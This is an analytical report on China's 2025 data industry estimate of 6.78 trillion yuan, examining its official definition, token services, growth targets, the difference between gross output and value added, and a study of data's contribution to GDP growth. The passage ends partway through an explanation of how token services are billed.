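# China's 6.78 trillion yuan data industry and its part in the AI boom

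## The 2025 figure and what China counts as its data industry

China's data industry is an official economic category covering businesses that turn data into products or services and help those products circulate. It includes image labellers, cloud providers, security firms and software developers. The Chinese government regards data as a factor of production, an input to making goods and services, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In 2023 it set up the National Data Administration (called the National Data Bureau in some English reports) to promote the use of data.

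On 28 August 2026 the Administration's research institute, the National Institute of Data Development, released the *China Data Industry Development Report 2026* at the China International Big Data Industry Expo, a trade fair in Guiyang, capital of the southwestern province of Guizhou. The institute put the industry's size at 6.78 trillion yuan (1.01 trillion US dollars) in 2025, according to China Daily's *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says* (2026). *6.78万亿元 我国数据产业稳健增长* (Gao and Xiang, 2026), from the state news agency, gives figures of 5.06 trillion yuan for 2023 and 5.86 trillion for 2024.

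Two groups of products account for 4.99 trillion yuan, or 73.6% of the total, according to the fullest press summary of the report, Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國數據產業規模超6萬億元* (2026). One is data-related software, which includes AI applications. The other is what the institute calls data resource products, which include token services, meaning the sale of AI model use priced by the small units of text a model processes. The remaining 1.79 trillion yuan presumably comes from professional services, security and infrastructure. The press summaries don't give separate figures for the two groups or for AI.

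Eastern China accounted for 5.23 trillion yuan, about 77% of the total. Guizhou, the inland province that hosts the fair, is a hub of the "East Data, West Computing" project, which moves heavy processing from the coast to western regions with plentiful wind and hydropower (Xinhua, *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom*, 2026). Many of the machines are in the west, but the east's larger share is roughly what one would expect if software sales bring in more than running data centres.

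### From factor of production to industry

The policy behind the category dates from 2019, when the Communist Party's Central Committee, at the fourth plenum of its 19th term, added data to its list of factors of production. The official survey of data resources, *全国数据资源调查报告（2023年）* (Tao, Xia and colleagues, 2024), describes China as the first country to do so. A 2020 central policy document on markets for factors of production then listed data alongside the four older factors.

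Treating data as an input like land means deciding who holds rights in it, who can sell it and who receives the proceeds. China had settled none of this in 2019. The Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, addressed these questions in a December 2022 framework usually called the "Data Twenty Articles". *“三年行动计划”发布*, a law firm's note (Xia, Xie and Wu, 2024), lists the four systems the framework called for: property rights in data, circulation and trading, the distribution of income from data, and governance. Xinhua Silk Road, an information service of the state news agency, calls the framework China's first set of systematic measures for realising the value of data as a factor of production.

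The National Data Administration followed in 2023. On the last day of that year, it issued its first programme with other departments. Xia and colleagues record that the programme picked 12 sectors for trials and aimed for more than 300 showcase uses of data by the end of 2026. Xinhua's *China generates over 32 zettabytes of data in 2023* (2024) reports an announcement by the Administration's head, Liu Liehong, that all 31 provincial-level regions had their own data bodies by April 2024.

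On 20 October 2026, after the institute's report, the government launched China National Data Group, a company set up to develop data resources and support AI. It is the hundredth state-owned enterprise run directly by the central government, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). Its founders include the three big telecoms operators and two power grid companies, and its general manager is a former deputy head of the National Data Administration. The state is therefore a large participant in the industry that its own institute measures.

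### The official definition

China had data policies but no official definition of a data industry until a guideline of 28 December 2024, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *数据产业的发展特点、模式和培育策略研究*. They work for a Beijing data company and write for local governments that want to attract such firms. Six government bodies signed the guideline, including the National Data Administration, the finance ministry and the securities regulator. *关于促进数据产业高质量发展的指导意见* (National Development and Reform Commission, 2024) defines the data industry as the emerging industry that uses modern information technology to develop data resources into products or services and promotes their circulation and use. The definition covers data collection, computing and storage, trading, development and use, security, and the building of data infrastructure.

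The guideline's signatories asked officials to cultivate six kinds of enterprise. The table gives an example of each, taken from the guideline or from the study by Wang and colleagues.

| Kind of enterprise | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data resource | Develops data it has lawfully obtained into products, often for one industry | A company that labels data for training AI models |
| Data technology | Builds tools for collecting, storing, processing and exchanging data | A developer of data integration software |
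| Data service | Supports trade in data with advice, matchmaking, compliance work and finance | An accounting firm that values a client's data for its balance sheet |
| Data application | Uses data to solve the problems of a particular industry | A software developer that builds analysis tools for hospitals |
| Data security | Protects data while organisations store, share and use it | A maker of encryption products |
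| Data infrastructure | Supplies computing capacity, cloud platforms and secure spaces for exchange | A public cloud provider |

The official definition of the data industry is broad. Besides firms whose product is data, such as labelling companies, credit-record suppliers and sellers of weather or shipping records, it includes the accountants who value data, the cloud providers that store it and the developers whose software runs on it. Many of these businesses existed long before the category. Wang and colleagues note that most data application firms grew out of ordinary software development, systems integration and IT maintenance, and that many data service firms are law and accounting practices with a new line of work. An established software company can therefore enter the data industry with much the same staff and customers as before.

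China has counted AI as part of the data industry from the start. The guideline's annex on priority technologies lists machine learning, pre-trained large models and cloud computing under data analysis, and labelling under data governance. The main text urges firms to develop "data as a service", "knowledge as a service" and "model as a service". "Model as a service" means renting out access to AI models, which the 2026 report calls token services. The Shanghai Data Bureau also counts AI models and agents as data products. The application form for its data product awards, the *优秀数据产品评选申报表*, includes "algorithm/model" and "AI agent" among the product types, alongside analysis reports and data interfaces.

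An older estimate shows how much the definition of the industry matters. In May 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV, in *2030年我国数据产业规模将达7.5万亿元* (2025), put the industry at more than 2 trillion yuan and 190,000 firms, and expected it to reach 7.5 trillion by 2030. Three months later the National Data Administration gave the figures that Wang and colleagues cite for 2024, which were 5.86 trillion yuan and over 400,000 firms. Growth cannot explain the gap, because the Administration also said that 5.86 trillion was 117% above the level at the end of 2020. That implies the industry was already at about 2.7 trillion yuan more than four years before CCTV's report. CCTV's estimate probably used a much narrower definition. The 2025 figure is nine-tenths of what CCTV expected for 2030, but this is not good evidence that the industry is years ahead of that forecast.

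Wang and colleagues report that most local governments also did not know the size of their own data industry, although they had systems for certifying "big data" companies, an older category. Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu each sorted the field into different groups. Provinces and cities such as Shandong, Hubei, Guizhou and Shenzhen had published their own standards for judging data companies. The national total therefore depends on decisions about which firms, and which of their sales, to count, though none of this shows that the total is wrong.

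### Output, and why it is larger than value

Xinhua's English report describes the 4.99 trillion yuan as "combined output value", and the institute's staff refer to the industry's total output value. Both terms suggest gross output, the full value of what firms produce, including the inputs they bought from other firms. GDP is built from value added, which is gross output minus those inputs.

A simplified example shows how gross output differs from value added. A labelling company that buys nothing from other firms sells a dataset to a model developer for 10 yuan. The developer trains a model and sells the use of it to a software company for 30. The software company builds an application and sells it to a factory for 100. The three sales add up to a gross output of 140, but the developer's 30 includes the 10 it paid for the dataset, and the software company's 100 includes the 30 it paid to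 use the model. Value added subtracts what each firm paid its suppliers, which leaves 10 for the labeller, 20 for the developer and 70 for the software company, a total of 100, equal to the price of the application.

All three firms in the example would count as part of China's data industry, so the sum of their output would include the dataset three times and the model twice. Gross output also includes whatever the industry buys from outside, such as the electricity that a data centre uses. It is a legitimate measure of how much business an industry does, but it isn't comparable with value added. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Value Added of China’s Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts the value added of the core digital industries, a broader group, at 14.09 trillion yuan in 2024, or 10.5% of GDP. Dividing 6.78 by 14.09 gives nearly half, which is a poor measure of the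 data industry's share of the core digital economy because it mixes output with value added and 2025 with 2024.

Gross output also depends on how firms divide the work among themselves. If the three companies in the example merged and reported only their sale to the factory, gross output would fall from 140 to 100, though the factory would receive the same application. Conversely, when a large company turns its data department into a subsidiary that bills the parent, measured output rises even if the department does the same work as before. Chinese policy encourages companies to create such subsidiaries. In the 2024 guideline, the signatories urged leading industrial firms and internet platforms to set up independent businesses for their data work, and Wang and colleagues advise local state-owned companies to separate their IT and digital centres into data companies. This may be sensible,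 since a specialist subsidiary can also sell to outsiders. But some of the industry's growth could come from companies billing for work they previously did in-house, and a gross output total doesn't show how much.

### Tokens and token services

The theme of the Guiyang fair was "Token: A New Path to Value of Data Elements".

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens and gives each one a number. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or, in Chinese, often a character or two. The model takes in these numbers and produces its answer one token at a time. Because each token takes computing work, providers can charge by the token, usually at a higher rate for output than for input. A company that sends a 2,000-token contract and gets back a 300-token summary pays for 2,300 tokens. It is buying processing by someone else's model on someone else's computers,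 and it acquires neither a dataset nor the model.

Officials like tokens because they can be counted. Wang Jingtao, deputy director of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told the fair that tokens can increasingly be measured, priced and traded, and offer a new way to observe how active AI is and how far it has spread through industry, according to China Daily. Liu (2026), in *2025年我国数据生产总量约占全球27%*, writes that tokens are becoming a new measure of AI and gives a national total of about 21,100 trillion tokens for 2025.

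It is less obvious why token sales should count as sales of a data product. The best case for it came from Yang Jie, president of the Internet Society of China, who told the fair that data is the foundation of AI, computing power its infrastructure, models its engine and applications its outlet, with tokens connecting the stages. On this view, the data that went into a model earns money when a token is sold, so the data industry can reasonably claim the sale. But the price of a token also has to cover chips, electricity and the engineers who built the model, and nobody records what share of it is owed to data. The institute classified token sales under data resources, though an accountant could just as reasonably put them under cloud computing or software.

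### How much of the industry is AI?

On the day of the release, Wang Wei, head of the institute's data resources department, concluded from the breakdown that data products and services "highly related" to AI now make up more than 70% of the industry's total output and have become the main force behind its growth (CCTV News, *中国数据产业规模超6万亿元*, 2026).

The only published figure that fits this statement is the 73.6%, and that figure measures something else. It is the share of two product groups that *contain* AI products. A supermarket might report that food and drink, including oysters, account for 90% of its sales, and nobody would conclude that it mostly sells oysters. The data-related software group includes AI applications, but if it follows the official definition it also holds databases, business reporting tools and the kind of systems that integrators have sold to banks and ministries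 for decades. The data resource group includes token services, but also, on the same reading, ordinary datasets and data feeds. (China Daily's English version blurs this by writing of "data-resource products involving token services", which could leave the impression that the whole group involves them.)

AI's share of the industry could therefore be almost anything. For illustration, AI products would account for 37% of the industry if they made up half of the two groups, and 7% if they made up a tenth. Nothing published on the day of the release shows which is closer. The share could even exceed the two groups' combined 73.6%, because the remaining 1.79 trillion yuan may include computing centres that mainly run AI models.

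Two pieces of evidence suggest that the newest part of AI is a modest part of the data industry. First, Zhang Ping'an, chairman of Huawei Cloud, told the fair that China's token consumption had grown more than a thousandfold in two years, according to China Daily. Token services must have been tiny at the start of that period, yet the institute's series already put the industry at 5.06 trillion yuan for 2023, about three-quarters of the 2025 level. Token sales therefore made up very little of the industry in 2023. Second, two days before the report came out, Hong Kong China News Agency carried a forecast by the research firm IDC that China's market for AI data services would exceed 7.8 billion yuan in 2026, about a thousandth of 6.78 trillion. IDC's category leaves out AI software and token sales, so the forecast doesn't measure AI's full share, but it gives some idea of how small the trade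 in data services for AI is compared with the whole data industry.

"Highly related" could mean something looser. Nearly all business software can supply data to an AI system or contain an AI feature. If that is enough to qualify, Wang Wei's 70% may well be right, but it would then reflect how far AI has reached into Chinese software and would not support the claim that AI products bring in most of the revenue.

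### Does the data industry speed up AI, or the reverse?

The claim that new data services accelerate AI comes mainly from state officials and state media, and it changes with the speaker. China Daily called data an "accelerator of AI" in a headline, but it quoted Hu Jianbo, the institute's director, as saying only that "the emergence of token services and other new forms of business is accelerating." Hu was describing how fast the services are appearing, not their effect on AI.

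Liu Liehong made the stronger claim. "AI development is heavily driven by data," he told the fair, in Xinhua's account, and added that the Administration promotes the building and use of high-quality datasets "wherever AI advances". The second remark implies the reverse, that datasets follow advances in AI. In Xinhua's *China promotes coordinated development of data industry, artificial intelligence* (2026), Yang Jie argued that qualities such as the richness and authenticity of data directly determine how deep a model's understanding goes. Experiments can test this claim about training, but it has no direct bearing on the sale of tokens, which begins once a model has been trained.

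For token services, the institute's report describes AI as driving growth in the data industry. Hong Kong China News Agency and Gao and Xiang both quote its statement that the use of agents is driving the growth of token services. This is plausible, because agents are AI programs that carry out a task in many steps, and every step uses tokens. The supporting figure is weak, though. The institute counted more than 3,400 patents granted for agents in 2025, with growth more than twice as fast as the year before, but patents measure invention and could rise without anyone buying more tokens.

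Others say the influence runs both ways. Wang Wei spoke of data and AI empowering each other. A year earlier, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, had said in *数据要素发展报告(2025 年)* (2025) that data lays the foundation for AI and AI widens the uses of data. This is hard to dispute, but the claim is so general that it is also difficult to test.

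Token services could speed up AI in at least two ways. First, they can lower the cost of starting, because a firm that pays by the token needs no chips of its own and no staff to train a model, and can stop paying if the experiment fails. Gao and Xiang describe one such platform that the telecoms operator China Unicom showed in Guiyang, with more than 230 models and tools for choosing, adapting and using them. Second, token services could improve the models themselves, as well as spread the use of existing ones. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued at the fair that in open-ended work such as scientific research, experiment, feedback and correction produce useful data during the task, and that models can learn from it. He called this "environment as data". The provider would have to keep records of this work and train on them, which many business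 customers will not want to allow.

The data industry and AI are also linked by definition. The institute counts token services and AI applications as part of the data industry, so when a factory subscribes to an AI model, the industry grows by the amount of the bill, even if no one has collected, cleaned or sold a new dataset. The two would therefore rise together even if neither drove the other's growth.

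## Official statistics: growth, targets and share of the economy

China's data industry grew 15.8% in 2024 and 15.7% in 2025, based on the institute's totals of 5.06 trillion yuan for 2023, 5.86 trillion for 2024 and 6.78 trillion for 2025. China Daily also reports 15.7% growth for 2025.

Growth was faster before that. Xinhua's *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period* (2025) reports Liu Liehong's announcement in August 2025 that the industry grew by 117% between 2020 and 2024, an average of 21.4% a year. Because the industry grew by only 15.8% in 2024, growth from 2020 to 2023 must have averaged about 23% a year.

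| Year | Output (trillion yuan) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2.70 (implied) | |
| 2023 | 5.06 | about 23% a year since 2020 (implied) |
| 2024 | 5.86 | 15.8% |
| 2025 | 6.78 | 15.7% |

These rates appear to be based on totals in current prices, so they would normally include some inflation. In 2025, however, consumer prices were flat and factory-gate prices fell by 2.6%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' annual statement on the economy, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). If the data industry's prices moved similarly, the volume of its output grew at least as fast as its sales.

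The steady growth rate slightly weakens the claim that AI has become the main force behind the industry's growth. Token consumption soared, yet the industry grew no faster in 2025 than in 2024. Perhaps token sales are still too small to affect the total, or perhaps they grew while older business slowed. The totals alone are not enough to tell.

### Did the definition stay the same?

The slowdown from 23% to 16% is real only if the institute measured the same industry throughout. The official definition dates from December 2024, so somebody must have calculated the 2020 total retrospectively by deciding which of that year's software and IT businesses fit the definition. A strict selection would lower the 2020 total and make later growth look faster.

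The figures for the last two years look more consistent. In August 2025, Liu put the 2024 figure at 5.86 trillion yuan, and the institute used the same number a year later when it calculated growth for 2025.

Official totals for China's digital industry are not always comparable from year to year. CAICT's *中国数字经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) puts the industry's revenue, which includes that of electronics, telecoms, software and internet companies, at 35.5 trillion yuan in 2024. *数字产业收入39.6万亿元 2025年信息化发展成绩单来了* (Li, 2026) reports the Cyberspace Administration's figures for 2025, which are revenue of 39.6 trillion yuan and growth of 8.8%. But 39.6 is 11.5% more than 35.5, so either statisticians revised the 2024 figure upward or the two bodies count different firms. Comparing the two totals directly would therefore overstate the growth.

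If the institute began counting a new kind of product in 2025 but did not revise the 2024 total to include it, some of the 15.7% growth would come from wider coverage. Token services are the obvious candidate, because the 2026 report features them so prominently. No published evidence shows that this happened, and the effect would probably be small, but even a small effect matters for one of the growth targets below.

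The forecasts for 2030 are further evidence that CCTV's estimate of May 2025 used a narrower definition. *2030年我国数据产业规模将达7.5万亿元* forecast 7.5 trillion yuan, assuming growth of more than 20% a year. By the end of August the official forecast was over 13 trillion, with growth of at least 15% a year, according to a short item on a news aggregator, GMT8 Press' *In 2030, it is estimated that the scale of China's data industry* (2025). The item credits the National Bureau of Statistics, probably a slip for the National Data Administration. The forecast could nearly double despite slower growth only if it started from a much higher base. Six years of 15% growth from 5.86 trillion would give 13.5 trillion, which fits the newer forecast. From the 2025 level, the industry would need to grow by about 14% a year to pass 13 trillion.

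### Two growth targets

Based on the published totals, the industry is well behind one of the government's two growth targets and barely ahead of the other.

The more ambitious target comes from the Administration's first programme, usually called the "Data ×" plan. The multiplication sign stands for the idea that data multiplies the value of labour, capital and other inputs. The National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024), as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls for "an average annual growth rate of more than 20 percent" in the data industry. The plan covers 2024 to 2026, so the target is most naturally read as an average over those three years, with 2023 as the base. China Daily's *Data guideline set to boost high-quality development* (2024) is less clear. It has the industry's annual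 growth rate passing 20% "by the end of 2026", which could refer to growth in 2026 alone.

If the target means 20% growth a year for three years from 5.06 trillion yuan, the industry has to reach 5.06 × 1.2³, or about 8.74 trillion yuan, in 2026. That would take 29% growth from 6.78 trillion, nearly twice the current rate. If the industry grows by 15.7% again, it will reach 7.84 trillion and miss the target by 0.9 trillion. It would also fall short if the target means 20% growth in 2026 alone, which would bring the industry to 8.14 trillion.

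The planners set the growth target a year before the official definition existed. CCTV's May 2025 forecast used the same rate of more than 20% but a much smaller industry, which suggests that the target was meant for a narrower group of businesses. That group may have grown faster than the industry as the institute now measures it, but no published series shows whether it did.

Officials have preferred to talk about the plan's other goals. In June 2026 Luan Jie, a deputy director of policy and planning at the Administration, said the Administration had identified 760 typical uses of data in 11 industries, against a target of 300. She also said the number of data products and services sold by companies had risen 29% in 2025, and their transaction value nearly 40%. Xinhua's *China sees accelerated growth in data value under three-year action plan* (2026), which reports the press conference,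 does not mention the 20% target.

The December 2024 guideline that defined the industry also set a slower pace of growth, with a target of more than 15% a year, compounded, to 2029, according to the Beijing municipal government's *China to boost high-quality development of data industry* (2024). Growth of 15% a year from 2024 would bring the industry to about 11.8 trillion yuan in 2029. The industry narrowly exceeded that rate in the first year, reaching 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, compared with the 6.74 trillion that growth of exactly 15% would have produced.

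The margin over the planned figure is about 40 billion yuan, or 0.6% of the total, and one new product group could account for that much. The 15.7% growth rate is therefore good evidence that the industry is growing at roughly the planned rate, but not that it is growing faster.

### More firms, slightly less output each

Hu Jianbo, the institute's director, said there were 482,000 data enterprises at the end of 2025, up 17.9% in a year (Gao and Xiang). That growth rate implies about 409,000 at the end of 2024, which is consistent with the "over 400,000" that Liu had announced.

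The number of firms thus grew faster than their output. Average output per firm fell nearly 2%, from about 14.3 million yuan in 2024 to 14.1 million in 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that established companies did worse, because China added some 73,000 data firms in a year, net of closures, and a firm that opened in the autumn has only a few months of sales to report. Output per firm at the older companies rose by at least 10% if the newcomers averaged less than about 4 million yuan each, but fell slightly if the newcomers were as large as the rest.

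Some of the newcomers may be existing businesses. A company that turns its data department into a subsidiary adds one to the number of firms, and so does an existing software company that registers as a data company, if the institute counts by registration.

The averages also suggest that the broader definition added larger firms. CCTV's older estimate of more than 2 trillion yuan and 190,000 firms works out at roughly 10.5 million yuan per firm, compared with 14.3 million in the newer series for 2024. If the broader definition kept the old firms and added others, the additions averaged about 17 or 18 million yuan each. One would expect them to be larger if they included established software and cloud companies. These comparisons are rough because both of CCTV's figures are lower bounds.

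### How did the institute arrive at 6.78 trillion yuan?

Neither the Administration nor the press coverage explains the method, and no public description of it has been found. The institute might have surveyed firms, used tax records, or added up the revenue reported under certain industry codes, and each approach would produce a different kind of error.

The National Data Administration runs a large annual survey of data under rules that the National Bureau of Statistics approved in January 2025. The Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) requires answers from public bodies, laboratories, banks, data exchanges and the central state-owned enterprises. It also covers IT firms that earn at least 20 million yuan from their main business and spend at least a tenth of that revenue on developing data technology and products. Companies in other sectors must answer if they have at least 100 million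 yuan of revenue and their own computing centre, data centre or private cloud.

Most data firms would fall below these thresholds. The average output in the institute's count is 14 million yuan per firm, and the typical firm's is presumably much lower, since a few very large firms raise the average. The survey also mainly measures how many terabytes of data an organisation produces, stores and exchanges, and how much computing capacity it has. But IT firms must report their revenue from data products and services, so the institute could have used the survey for the larger companies and estimated the rest. The rules don't mention an estimate of the industry's size, only that the Administration will publish the results in its yearly report on data resources.

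Tax records would cover small firms better. They show what a company earned, but usually not how much of it came from data, so someone would still have to decide how to count, for example, a law firm that spends a tenth of its time on data compliance. They may also miss some data activity. Zou (2026), in *The Impact of China's Digital Economy Development on Value-Added Tax*, a paper from a think tank at Peking University's business school in Shenzhen, argues that some of the collection, processing and circulation of data currently goes untaxed.

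The simplest method would be to use industry codes. Every Chinese company has a code for its main activity, and the statistics bureau already collects revenue by code. The institute could count all or a fixed part of the revenue under software, data processing and a few related codes. The result would then rise and fall almost automatically with the software industry. Chinese software revenue grew by 13.2% in 2025, to 15.48 trillion yuan, which is close to the data industry's 15.7% growth. But an industry that consists largely of software should grow at a similar rate under any method, so the similarity does not prove that the institute used industry codes.

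The National Bureau of Statistics, by contrast, publishes at least an outline of its method for the digital economy. It names the classification it follows, the 126 detailed industries it includes and the economic census as a main source. It also announces revisions, as in its *Value Added of China's Core Industries of Digital Economy* (2025), which changed the 2023 estimate to 12.76 trillion yuan after the census. Until the institute publishes similar details, its total is best read as an official estimate of uncertain accuracy, more useful for the direction of growth than for the exact level.

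### Why the industry is not 4.8% of GDP

The institute's total of 6.78 trillion yuan for the data industry appears to be gross output, while GDP measures value added. The total equals 4.8% of China's 2025 GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan, but this percentage is not the industry's share of the economy.

The digital industry as a whole shows how large the error can be. Its revenue of 39.6 trillion yuan in 2025 equals 28% of GDP. Yet Li, citing the same government report, puts the value added of the core digital industries at a little over 10.5% of GDP, or nearly 15 trillion yuan. For every yuan of value added there were about 2.7 yuan of revenue. (The match is imperfect, as the revenue figure and the value-added figure may not cover exactly the same firms.)

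If the data industry had the same ratio, its value added would be about 2.5 trillion yuan, or 1.8% of GDP. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the digital industry includes makers of phones and computers, which spend much of their revenue on components. A software company spends most of its money on its own staff, whose wages count as value added. If value added were 60% of the data industry's output, the industry's share of GDP would be 2.9%. A share between 2% and 3% seems a reasonable guess, but nobody has published accounts for the industry.

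Growth in output is not a reliable guide to growth in value added either. CAICT reports that value added in Chinese electronics manufacturing rose by 11.8% in 2024, while revenue rose by 7.3%. CAICT takes this as a sign of better technology and efficiency. Falling prices could also explain part of the gap, since official growth rates for value added normally exclude price changes and revenue growth does not. In the data industry, revenue could grow faster than value added if companies keep turning their data departments into subsidiaries.

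A regional comparison is more reliable because it compares two shares. Eastern China produces 77% of the data industry's output but only 52% of GDP. The industry is much more concentrated in the rich coastal provinces than the economy as a whole, despite a decade of data centre building in inland provinces like Guizhou.

### Other measures of the digital economy

Several larger figures circulate alongside the 6.78 trillion yuan. They differ in what they include and in whether they measure revenue or value added, but news reports sometimes treat them as measures of the same thing.

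| Measure | Source | Year | Type of figure | Trillion yuan | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data industry | The institute | 2025 | Output | 6.78 | Not comparable |
| Software revenue | National Bureau of Statistics | 2025 | Revenue | 15.48 | Not comparable |
| Digital industry revenue | Li | 2025 | Revenue | 39.6 | Not comparable |
| "Digital factor-driven" industries | National Bureau of Statistics | 2024 | Value added | 2.65 | 2.0% |
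| Core digital industries | National Bureau of Statistics | 2024 | Value added | 14.09 | 10.5% |
| Digital economy, narrower estimate | Zou | 2025 | Value added | 34.4 | 24.5% |
| Digital economy, wider estimate | CAICT | 2024 | Value added and estimated gains in other industries | 59.2 | 43.8% |

The statistics bureau defines core digital industries as those that supply digital technology, products, services and infrastructure, or depend on them entirely. Their value added grew by 10.5% in 2024, in current prices. The data industry's output grew by 15.8% that year, so its share of the digital sector probably rose, although output and value added can't be compared exactly.

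The core industries include a category the bureau calls "digital factor-driven", which sounds like the data industry and has 2.65 trillion yuan of value added, 18.8% of the core. That is close to the rough 2.5 trillion calculated above for the data industry, but probably by coincidence. Much of what the institute counts is software, which fits better in the bureau's largest category, the application of digital technology, with 6.19 trillion.

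The two estimates of the whole digital economy differ widely, mainly because they credit digital technology with different amounts of ordinary industries' output. When a steel mill installs sensors and planning software, it makes more steel or makes it more cheaply, and both estimates count part of its output in the digital economy. Zou divides this part into the output the mill owes to using digital equipment and services in place of other inputs, such as labour or buildings, and the gain from everything else in the mill working more productively. Across all industries, the two components total 18.5 trillion yuan, on top of 15.9 trillion for the information and communications industries themselves.

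CAICT similarly defines its wider estimate as the extra output and efficiency that traditional industries gain from digital technology, and adds digital government and the work of turning data into something of value. Its total is 25 trillion yuan higher than Zou's, for an earlier year. Most of the difference must come from the benefits that CAICT assigns to other industries, which it estimates with a model, because the value added of the digital industries themselves is only about 15 trillion yuan on any of these measures. CAICT describes its figures as academic research, not official statistics.

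Software is the most useful comparison for the data industry in the table, because both figures are for 2025, both roughly measure revenue, and software firms make up a good part of the data industry. The data industry equals 44% of software revenue, and the two product groups that contain AI applications and token services together equal 32% of software revenue. A modest change in the share of software that counts as "data-related" would move the data industry's total by a trillion yuan.

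### Data in the national accounts

Statisticians are meanwhile changing how they treat data in GDP. The rules come from the System of National Accounts, an international standard that the United Nations maintains with other organisations. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version in March 2025, and *国民账户体系视角下数据资产统计测度研究* (Zhu Facang, Shi Qiule and colleagues, 2025) explains what it changes.

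Neither the previous version, from 2008, nor the Chinese system of 2016 identifies the production of data as a separate activity. The new standard defines data as information obtained by observing events, recorded in digital form and used in production. A digital record of rain falling on a field, or of a customer's walk through a shop, can be data because it takes labour and equipment to make, but the rain and the walk themselves are not data. The standard now treats data as an asset that businesses produce, like software or the results of research. It splits the old category of "computer software and databases" into one category for software and another for data and databases.

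Most companies never sell their data, so it has no market price. The new standard values such data at what it cost to produce: wages, bought inputs, the use of equipment, and taxes. It also treats all of this spending as investment. An asset is supposed to last more than a year, and some data is useless within a week, but statisticians have no practical way to separate short-lived data from the rest, so they count everything and assume a fairly short average life.

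Suppose a supermarket chain pays analysts 10 million yuan to build and maintain records of what its customers buy. If statisticians don't recognise the records as a product, they treat the wages only as a cost of selling groceries. Under the new standard, the chain has also produced an asset worth at least 10 million yuan, and GDP is higher by about that amount.

None of this would appear in the 6.78 trillion yuan, because the supermarket is not a data company and sells no data. Conversely, the institute counts the full price of a software subscription, though the new standard would treat little of it as data. The two approaches overlap only partly because the institute measures businesses that supply data products, software and infrastructure, while the national accounts will measure data regardless of who produces it.

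### How much of China's growth comes from data?

Zhu and colleagues used the new rules to estimate how much data Chinese companies produce for themselves and how much it adds to economic growth. China has no official survey of the working time that goes into data, so they relied on job advertisements.

The researchers collected more than 160 million job advertisements from the main Chinese recruitment sites and matched them to 1,601 official occupations. They removed 427 occupations that have almost nothing to do with data, such as firefighters and make-up artists. For each remaining occupation, they used the share of advertisements that mention at least one data skill as the share of people who work with data at all. To estimate how much of their working time these people spend on data, they compared the wording of the advertisements with those for 20 occupations, such as data analyst, that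 they treated as working on data full-time. The closer the wording, the larger the share of time they assumed.

For marketing staff, about 10% work with data and spend about 20% of their time on it, so 2% of the occupation's wages count as the cost of producing data. The researchers added up these wages across all occupations:

*labour cost of data = sum of (share of staff × share of time × number employed × average wage)*

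They then added about 40% for bought inputs, equipment and taxes. They took this ratio from a survey of 3,061 software companies in Zhejiang province, assuming that producing data costs much the same as producing software.

By this method, Chinese companies invested 1.29 trillion yuan in data in 2022, or 1.06% of GDP, up from 0.38% in 2000. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates the comparable share at about 0.75% in the United States, and in Canada it is between 1.7% and 2.3%. Each country's statisticians made different assumptions.

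Next they estimated capital from investment. They assumed that data lasts ten years at most and loses its usefulness slowly at first and faster later. They then calculated the services that the accumulated data provides each year, much like the yearly rental value of a fleet of lorries. Finally they used growth accounting, a standard method that divides a country's growth among its inputs. Each input's contribution is its weight among all inputs multiplied by its growth rate, and the method attributes any remaining growth to general improvements in productivity.

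Data capital accounted for an average of 19.36% of Chinese economic growth between 2020 and 2022, according to the study. Research and development accounted for 12.68%, and computers and communications equipment for 22.53%. In each of the three periods between 2002 and 2015, data contributed less than 3%.

If this is right, data matters far more to the Chinese economy than the size of the data industry would suggest. But there are good reasons to treat the 19% with caution, the most important being that it depends on the choice of price index. Nobody publishes a price index for data, so the researchers used the factory-gate price of computers and other electronics, which has fallen for years. When prices fall, the same spending counts as a larger quantity of data. When the researchers used the general price index for GDP instead, their estimate of data capital services in 2020 dropped from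 830 billion yuan to 273 billion. They report that the contribution to growth also falls with other indices. If it fell in the same proportion, it would be around 6%.

The weight of data in the calculation also looks high. In the study, data capital added 0.74 percentage points to growth in 2022, when data capital services grew by 16.6%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives data a weight of between 4% and 5% among all inputs, even though companies invested only about 1% of GDP in it. The study's price index probably explains much of this too, because it values recent data at the high electronics prices of 2000.

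The period studied makes the share look even larger. Growth was weak and erratic during the pandemic, and the study estimates that buildings and real estate subtracted 12.3% from it. When one large input pulls down growth that is already low, each of the other inputs accounts for a larger share of the total. The authors also checked their investment series against eight indicators, including mobile internet traffic and the number of internet users, and found correlations above 0.95. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because almost all digital measures in China rose steadily after 2000 and would correlate with one another anyway.

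Even a perfect estimate would be of little use for understanding AI, because the study ends in 2022, before Chinese companies began buying tokens in any quantity. Growth accounting also measures only an input's growth and weight, and doesn't test whether more data caused more output.

To estimate investment, Zhu and colleagues counted only the data that companies produce for their own use. They set purchases, sales, imports and exports of data to zero because so little data is traded in the market. The institute's series puts the data industry at 5.06 trillion yuan one year after the study period ends. The assumption and the figure can both be right if very little of the industry's output is the sale of data.

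## Usage records: token services and computing capacity

AI model providers meter every token they process, so token services should be among the easier parts of the data industry to measure. China publishes a national token count but not what customers paid, so any revenue estimate has to combine the count with market prices.

### How a token service works

Suppose a hotel uses an AI model to answer its guests' questions. The hotel's software sends each question to a token platform, along with the hotel's standing instructions and the conversation so far. The platform splits this text into tokens and passes them to the chips that run the model. The platform may own or rent these chips. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes the rental business, in which operators pool different kinds of processors and let customers use them on demand. The model processes the whole input and generates an answer,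 and the platform counts the tokens in both.

The platform then bills the hotel. At illustrative prices of 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens, a request with 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens costs less than 0.01 yuan.

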